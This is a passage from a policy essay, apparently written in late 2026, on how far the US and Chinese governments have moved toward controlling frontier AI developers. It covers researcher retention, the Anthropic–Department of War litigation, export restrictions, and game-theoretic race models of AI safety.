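The model's weights would be the easiest asset to take, because officials could copy them in hours. With the company's software and enough chips, they could keep using the model without its developers' help. But the model would become outdated, and jhallard expects it to fall behind the best private models within three months, and perhaps behind what a skilled amateur can run at home within a year. This would probably matter for cyber operations, where a small advantage can decide whether an attack succeeds, though it might not matter for translating documents.

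Much of the computing hardware that AI companies use belongs to other firms, so seizing Anthropic would not give the government every data centre that runs Claude. The government would also inherit Anthropic's bills for compute. Cloud providers might refuse to serve the new owner, though a priority order under the Defense Production Act could probably compel them to.

The government also does not need to nationalise a company to get chips. It can buy them, which would not provoke a lawsuit, and can use a priority order to have them delivered first. The Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is less than Anthropic alone has committed to spend on compute for one year.

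A takeover would therefore be worthwhile mainly for the company's ability to make the next model, and most of that ability depends on its staff.

### Would the researchers stay?

Some of what AI researchers know is tacit: they can use it but have never fully written it down. jhallard says no company has a dependable recipe for a frontier model. Researchers choose settings by instinct, and an experiment sometimes works brilliantly for reasons nobody can explain. Similarly, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no laboratory trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s succeeded from written instructions alone. The successful teams had learned from people who had already built one.

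The government could seize all of a company's documents and still lack its researchers' unwritten knowledge, and it cannot force them to work. Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. Congress could revive the military draft, but a conscripted researcher could easily do the minimum. After President Truman seized the coal mines in 1946, the miners went on strike that November while the mines were under federal control. They returned in December after a court fined their union heavily. Officials would find it much harder to tell whether a researcher was offering her best ideas than whether a miner was cutting coal.

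jhallard imagines a company declining by stages under government pressure. After officials force it to remove a model's refusals, staff stop working late and begin to write memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors take fright, and the government guarantees the company's debts in return for seats on the board and more classified work, which divides the staff into those with security clearances and those without. Customers move to better models. In the end the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment, and each stage makes the next one worse without anyone managing to correct it. A real government might notice the damage and ease off.

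Past staff revolts give mixed evidence about whether researchers would quit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated Altman, and hardly anyone left. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, but only about a dozen were reported to have resigned. Google then let the contract expire. Researchers can clearly put great pressure on an employer by threatening to leave, but it is much harder to know whether they would go if the employer were the state and would not back down.

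Whether researchers stayed after a takeover would depend partly on where else they could work. If the government seized one company, rivals would quickly try to hire its researchers, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people joining a competitor. If it seized all the companies, researchers who wanted to do frontier work elsewhere would have to go abroad. Since 2022, export rules have restricted Americans from helping China make advanced chips, and some left their jobs at Chinese firms as a result. A similar rule for AI might keep some researchers from leaving, but it would not make them more enthusiastic about their work.

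Paying researchers to stay is a more obvious option than compelling them. Ordinary civil service salaries stop just below $200,000, a small fraction of what leading researchers earn. The government could avoid that limit by employing them through a contractor, as it did when the University of California ran Los Alamos. But researchers who owned shares would receive cash for them as compensation for the takeover, which would make it easier to leave. According to jhallard, many senior researchers are already rich enough to choose work for its purpose or interest.

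Meta, the owner of Facebook, hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had not regained a place among the leading American developers. This suggests that high pay alone does not produce a frontier team. It also weakens the claim that a few departing researchers take a company's know-how with them, since Meta would then have acquired it by hiring them. If much of the knowledge lies in the team as a whole and its tools, a government that kept most of the team together could keep the company at the frontier even if some famous researchers left.

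Some researchers might stay for patriotic reasons. The physicists at Los Alamos accepted army security and a remote site because they feared a German bomb, and a war with China or a devastating cyberattack might persuade AI researchers to accept similar conditions. They would be much less likely to stay if the seizure began as a quarrel over contract terms, especially at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety.

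Security clearances could help the government keep know-how from spreading, because people who have held them must protect classified information even after they leave. Requiring clearances would also shrink the team, since foreign citizens generally cannot get them. jhallard suggests that officials could exploit this by giving exemptions and faster visas to staff at companies that cooperate. That might move researchers to the government's preferred company, but those with good offers from London or Toronto might take them instead.

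The best counter-argument is that AI may soon do more of the research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is very difficult to coerce, in jhallard's view, but one with 15 executives supervising automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. The government could then gain control by replacing a few managers, and if the model had learned to do the researchers' work, a copy of the weights would contain much of their know-how. This gives a government a reason to wait, but nobody knows whether AI will be able to replace the last few dozen people, and if it does, the company will probably cost far more than $1.5 trillion.

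## How far have governments already moved toward control?

No US president had tried to take over an AI company by December 2026. The federal government worked mainly through contracts, export rules and requests that companies found awkward to refuse, and Congress gave it no new powers over them. The government still took several steps toward control, though it did not keep all of them in place.

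The federal government's move toward control began with the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, a narrower duty than the federal one. The next big federal step concerned whether a company could limit how the military used its model.

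### Anthropic and the Department of War

The government had twice accepted the terms it later fought over. In the summer of 2024 the Biden administration agreed a contract for using Claude on classified systems, as Dean Ball recounted in his Hoover Institution interview. The contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and weapons that find and kill a target without human intervention. The Trump administration expanded it a year later and kept both limits. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, then reviewed the contracts and decided to insist on all lawful use. During months of talks Anthropic gave up many of its other restrictions, but not those two.

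In January 2026 Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had fallen behind. Officials may already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that they might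 one day be vital to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them and the department had not accepted his offer of joint research.

The weapons limit could therefore lapse as the technology improved, but the surveillance limit would remain until Congress changed the law. A promise to obey existing law would not have satisfied Amodei on surveillance, because the practice he feared is largely legal. Ball adds that "all lawful use" leaves open who decides what is lawful. He thinks the administration meant that it would decide for itself until a court stopped it.

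Michael gave the department's reasons on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, and that many of the department's suppliers develop weapons. If neither they nor the department could use Claude for what they needed, he said, the company was "a risk to our supply chain". His list is longer than Amodei's two limits, autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, which are also the only ones the court opinion mentions. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms of service, or reading the limit on weapons very broadly.

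In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the department's case more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a supplier the armed forces depend on keeps control over lawful military uses of its product, because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do. Ball would accept that as a reason to change supplier, but not as a reason to punish the old one.

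On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal decision of 3 March covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, so Microsoft, for example, could keep using Claude for other work. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave officials up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

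The department announced a deal with OpenAI within hours of the break, and by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. As Ball understood it in March, the OpenAI deal did not contain Anthropic's limits. OpenAI relied instead on technical safeguards, such as a model that could recognise and refuse requests for mass surveillance.

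The dispute did Anthropic little visible financial harm. Besides the Pentagon contract, Harris and Cho identify only one federal award, worth $18,960, from the State Department. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude. But the day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models after the talks collapsed, to support operations in the Iran war.

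### Two courts and two procurement laws

Officials had relied on two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked one designation provisionally that month and permanently on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

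The government won on the other designation on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that the department could exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the majority thought this fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

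The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. Judge Lin read the law in her case as requiring a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have. The appeals court did not disagree with this, but held that the 2018 Act requires no such motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, and nearly all current models refuse some requests. OpenAI's technical safeguards would work by refusing requests, so a future secretary could use the same argument against OpenAI.

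Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations asked the court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth reached his conclusion before his reasons, because he announced his decision four days before he made the formal finding. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". Their point about timing is hard to answer, but courts usually leave the choice of military suppliers to the executive, and there can be a sound reason for a decision even when the process was flawed.

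On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He notes that since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

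Excluding Anthropic is not a step on the ladder, because it gives officials no say over what the company builds or sells to anyone else. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have taken the government to the rung of priority contracts, but he never did. He gained more with other suppliers. According to Amodei's statement, the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and by May eight other companies in the industry, including competitors of Anthropic, were on the department's classified systems. They presumably accepted some version of those terms to win business.

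### The June order on early access

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new models before release, but companies can choose whether to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had already joined when the department announced on its website that Google, Microsoft and xAI were joining too. Officials took the announcement down shortly afterwards, which Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

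Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, went further. The White House had withdrawn a slightly different version in late May. Under the order, a company developing a sufficiently advanced model can give the government access to it for 30 days before release. Officials test the model against classified benchmarks and keep the company's information confidential. The order rejects any requirement for a licence or official approval, so a company may decline to take part, and may release a model that tested badly.

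Triolo calls the result "state access without formal state control". He reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation before a major launch, whatever the order requires. The executives had good reason to be cautious in June 2026, because the Department of War had spent the spring trying to remove one of their competitors from its supply chain. A company that wants federal contracts or permission to export has a lot to lose by declining a formally optional request.

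### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after issuing an order that rejected licensing, the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market. On 9 June, Anthropic had worked with the government to release Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. The same day, it released a similarly capable public version, Fable 5, with added safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

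Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June and the models returned. The export rule had in effect withdrawn them from American customers as well as foreign ones for 18 days.

According to Anthropic's statement, as Triolo relays it, the government believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials published no evidence. Press reports traced the warning to Amazon Web Services, the cloud business through which Amazon sells access to Claude. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. Outsiders cannot judge who was right, because many details remain classified or disputed.

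Triolo thinks the episode matters mainly because nobody knew who had the authority to decide. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised a process in a few days. He expects this to produce demands for formal review and mandatory reporting. He also warns that foreign governments and businesses that might lose an American model overnight have more reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model, which Washington cannot switch off.

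The restriction counts as licensing, since officials decided who could use a finished model and Anthropic had to comply. But a real licensing system would include published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, and it would normally act before release. The model had been in public use for three days when the order came, so anyone who wanted to exploit the jailbreak had already had a chance.

### Shares and voluntary promises

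The US government bought its largest stake in the AI supply chain in August 2025, when it took about 10 per cent of Intel, which makes chips but does not train frontier models. The government converted $8.9 billion in federal grants that Intel had been due to receive into shares. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Trump had publicly demanded the chief executive's resignation two weeks earlier, so Intel was not entirely free when it negotiated the deal.

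The US government has also taken money from chipmakers without taking shares. In the same month, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Kalash counts such deals, along with the Intel stake, as evidence that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. But his definition also includes subsidies and purchasing, which would make most defence suppliers and many farms partly nationalised. As of December 2026, no frontier developer seems to have given the government shares. OpenAI had offered 5 per cent, which led to discussion but no announced deal.

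An episode at Nvidia in November 2026 suggests that a president may not need shares to influence a company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November during a scandal, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, who reinstated Huang by 23 November. The government had no vote on Nvidia's board, but it decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and that probably gave the president's calls more weight than a passive stake would have.

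The White House Accord of 29 September is more limited than any of these measures. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not give officials a right to see or delay a model. Its value will depend on whether the auditors are independent and publish what they find.

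On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, he told reporters in remarks quoted by CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The name therefore does not mean that the government thinks superintelligence has arrived. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter. The appointment could help settle who speaks for the government in the next dispute like the one over Fable 5, but it cannot create a legal power to stop a release.

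### Bills and the new Congress

References to nationalisation in Congress have so far been about planning for it. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal contains the same phrase about nationalisation as Senator Blackburn's draft. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and draw up options for Congress in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Nationalisation would be one of those options, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

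Some members of Congress want to stop development instead of taking it over. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A ban would give the state great power over AI companies without requiring it to own or run any of them.

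The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives is more modest. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, but by late November she was revising it without his agreement. According to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override state AI laws only where they are weaker than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, and add disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. These changes would make reporting compulsory again, in much more detail than Biden's order did, but would not let an official block a release. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to give officials that power in cases of catastrophic risk.

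The midterm elections of 3 November made such laws more likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Democrats will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. They also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled it out, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

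The parties agree more about chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding further chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. Such rules give the US government firm control over who gets American compute abroad but don't restrict what American companies train at home.

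### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. At the May summit in Beijing, their officials raised the idea of a dialogue on governing frontier models, mainly because of Mythos. In Washington in September, the two leaders set up that dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump ruled out anything stronger, telling reporters afterwards that the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes".

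The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that Bessent did not expect the agreement to affect their competition for supremacy in AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The agreement therefore has no definition of a major operation and no way to check that either side complies. In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower but much clearer promise that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

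Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. By the end of November, then, neither government had accepted a limit on what its companies could train. Bessent argued that American companies had to stay at the frontier because they were the best defence against Chinese models. That argument gives Washington a motive to help them as well as control them.

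### How China steers its companies

The Chinese government already has compulsory powers that American officials lack. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their systems before they can lawfully offer generative AI to the Chinese public. Regulators look closely at how the models answer political questions. China in effect licenses public release, but the rules generally exempt research and internal use, so a company does not need a licence to train a model.

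Triolo lists other, less open forms of influence, including Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, national planning and partnerships with state-owned companies. Officials can tell a company informally what they want, and its managers know that those officials control much of what the company needs. The state also sometimes buys a small stake in a company. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its three-member board. This is close to a golden share, because it gives the state influence far out of proportion to its investment.

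Compute is becoming another way for China's government to steer AI developers. The agency that supervises the country's largest state-owned companies is urging them to build more computing capacity and share it through industrial partnerships. The government's latest five-year plan provides for leasing compute, buying it for public use, evaluating models and directing computing capacity nationally. Triolo compares the whole arrangement to an exoskeleton that the state builds around private companies. A developer that depends on state compute will find it hard to ignore official priorities, even if the state owns none of its shares.

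Triolo argues that Beijing could lose its best engineers in a takeover. He draws on China's own policy documents, which include promises of better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private business. He takes these promises as evidence that officials know orders alone will not work. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy.

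The argument about talent would be stronger if Chinese researchers could easily leave. Newspapers reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States. The state can probably keep many of its best people in the country, and if it seized every major company, they would have few other places to do the same work. But it could not make them contribute their best ideas, and a company run by officials would probably work more slowly. The talent argument is therefore a good explanation of Beijing's restraint in ordinary times. In a war over Taiwan, officials might accept slower research to be certain who was in charge.

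Triolo names several other events that could bring harsher measures. A company might become indispensable and then resist official guidance, or a model might cause a serious safety or political incident. Evidence that an American company had crossed a dangerous threshold could also alarm Beijing. He thinks the first response would still be tighter licensing and direct instructions, because the state would have little to gain from ownership unless it found those measures inadequate.

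### Are Chinese AI companies nationalised in all but name?

American analysts often treat China's private AI companies as branches of the state. The easiest way to test this view is to ask separately who owns the companies, who makes their decisions and how many there are.

Private investors own most of China's leading AI developers, and some of these companies have sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The developers also compete fiercely. If the state ran the industry as one enterprise, it would have little reason to let DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others spend heavily on training rival models, or to let them give the weights away to American users. Open-weight releases serve Beijing's wish for influence abroad, but they also help companies trying to win customers from better-known American rivals.

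Control over decisions is harder to judge. The Chinese government decides which models may serve the public, and it seems to influence which chips companies buy. By 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own industry. A company short of compute would normally want the better chip, so official pressure to buy Chinese chips is probably part of the explanation. American conditions and Nvidia's decision to halt shipments may explain the rest.

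Military work might be the best test, since a nationalised AI industry would surely serve the armed forces. Triolo says there is no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry. The Pentagon disagrees at least in part, because it lists Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies. The listing reflects American officials' judgement of each company as a whole and doesn't show what its AI researchers do. But China's military is secretive, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove much either.

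Chinese analysts make the same accusation against the United States. They point to the dispute over Claude and to the Anthropic engineers who work inside the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications. The standard that some Americans apply to China is too loose to be useful, because it would also count Anthropic as nationalised, even though its shareholders own it and it was suing the government at the time.

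The claim is more accurate about what Beijing could do than about what it does now. A Chinese company that received a direct order in a crisis could not realistically defeat it in court, whereas Anthropic won one of its two cases and kept both of its limits. Day to day, Chinese companies seem to choose most of their own research and products within boundaries that the state sets and can move.

### India, the Gulf and Europe

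Other governments mostly use money or regulation. India gives its developers public funding and access to compute, and Kalash cites reports that the government might take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Gulf states invest through their sovereign wealth funds, which gives them shares in foreign AI companies and data centres at home but little authority over frontier training. The European Union is raising money for large public computing centres called AI factories and gigafactories. Its AI Act also goes further than US law by letting the European Commission demand information about the most capable models and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. The Commission can use these powers against an American company without owning a stake in it, but it cannot stop the company from training the model in the United States.

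### The rungs reached by December 2026

| Rung | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Compelled federally until January 2025; voluntary since then, except under state laws such as California's | Compelled for services open to the public |
| Pre-release testing | Voluntary under the June order, with growing pressure to take part | Compelled for services open to the public |
| Licensing | No permanent system; a compelled restriction on two models for 18 days | Compelled in effect for public release, but not for training |
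| Priority contracts | Threatened against Anthropic and never imposed; other suppliers agreed terms | Official guidance, public purchasing and state compute, which companies can rarely ignore |
| Equity stake | About 10% of Intel, by agreement under pressure; 5% of OpenAI discussed | Small stakes in some companies, sometimes with a board seat |
| Merged project | None | None known |
| Seizure | None | None known |

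Both times Washington used compulsion against Anthropic, it relied on a law that Congress had written for another purpose, one to protect military supply chains and the other to control exports. Officials could use these laws quickly, but only to exclude a supplier or restrict who could have a finished model. The voluntary measures cover more of a model's development, because early testing and outside audits can reveal a danger before release. But they depend on the consent of companies, which could withdraw it under commercial pressure. No federal official had a clear legal power to stop a dangerous training run.

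## Would one national project be safer than several companies?

Advocates of a national AI project expect it to make AI safer because a single developer would have no American rival to beat, and spies would have only one set of model weights to steal. Formal models mostly support the first argument, though they also suggest that a government could get much of the same benefit without merging the companies. It is harder to say whether a merger would stop spies, because a project holding the country's best AI would attract much more determined thieves.

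### A race with two teams, and with five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

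A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by cutting corners. If μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to that team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if it wins. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety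 if μ/(en) is above 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Each team takes more risks when it has more rivals because it is less likely to win, which gives it less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI, while a given cut in safety improves its chance of winning by just as much.

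Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Importance of skill (μ) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
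| 10 | Its own capability | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Five teams are safer than two only when skill matters a lot and each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often with more teams.

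The model's assumptions guarantee that a single project would be safe, so its result isn't evidence that a real one would be. In the model, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. A lone team would win at any speed, so it would take every precaution. A real project might be careless, or hurry to meet a president's deadline. It might also be racing a foreign rival, in which case there would still be two teams.

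Other assumptions may make competition look more dangerous than it is. One is that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes this assumption and finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads make a big difference to who wins. It also finds that information about rivals can reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

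Two more assumptions probably make the race look safer than it is. One is that only the winner can cause a disaster, though a losing company's AI could also do harm. The other, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster affects all the firms equally. A company that expected outsiders to suffer most of the damage would have even less reason to be careful.

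### Slowing down without merging

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. They race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that gets there sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every company, and each company counts only its own share of that loss.

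| Arrangement in Gan's model | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| A common speed rule for every company | 69 months | 6% |
| The same rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the 75 per cent for three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. If the starting figure were 25 per cent, the common rule would lower the risk to about 4 per cent. These percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between arrangements is more informative than any single figure.

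In Gan's model, a single developer chooses the same pace as several companies under a common rule, because it has no rival to take the prize and bears the whole loss. A merger therefore has no advantage over a rule that every company obeys. One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less. If one of the three companies slows to the pace the rule would require, the others slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

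The 6 per cent figure is also much too hopeful for a national project. To reach it, the developer would have to spend less than a thousandth of its compute on capability research and take almost six years over work it could finish in 18 months. A government that had merged its companies to stay ahead of China would be very unlikely to wait that long. The 12-month limit is more realistic, and it leaves the risk at nearly half.

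Competing companies might even restrain each other without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by pausing. In between, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

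Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. AI companies make new choices every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide. Their finding supports making companies disclose what their unreleased AI systems can do.

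*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry is split among more firms, they put a larger share of their resources into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

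In this model, mergers can reduce the danger. A government project that puts safety first and competes with the private firms can also reduce it, even though it adds a developer, because the firms respond by becoming more cautious. How the extra developer behaves can therefore matter more than the number of developers.

Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may rush to release AI when there is a large reward for being first, but may also hold back and let a rival discover the dangers. In 2026, AI companies' behaviour looked much more like rushing.

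### Racing inside a single project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), which they call a rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask how combining all Western AGI development into one project would affect race dynamics, power concentration and security against theft. For each, they look for side effects that might cancel out the obvious benefit. They conclude that it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power.

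Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but they think the reduction might be modest because teams inside the project could still compete. Four teams might ask the director for compute when there is only enough for one large training run, and the team that promised the most impressive model could win by playing down the model's risks. The director could stop this more easily than the government can stop a race between companies, since all four teams would work for the same organisation, but someone would have to tell the director about the risks.

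Competition can also reward safety. A company has a reason to look for faults in its rivals' models and to publish safety research that makes it look more responsible. It may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson don't claim to know whether these "races to the top" would outweigh the pressure to cut corners. Customers can notice a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but they can't judge what a company does with a model it hasn't released. Competition is therefore likely to improve the safety of products more than the safety of research.

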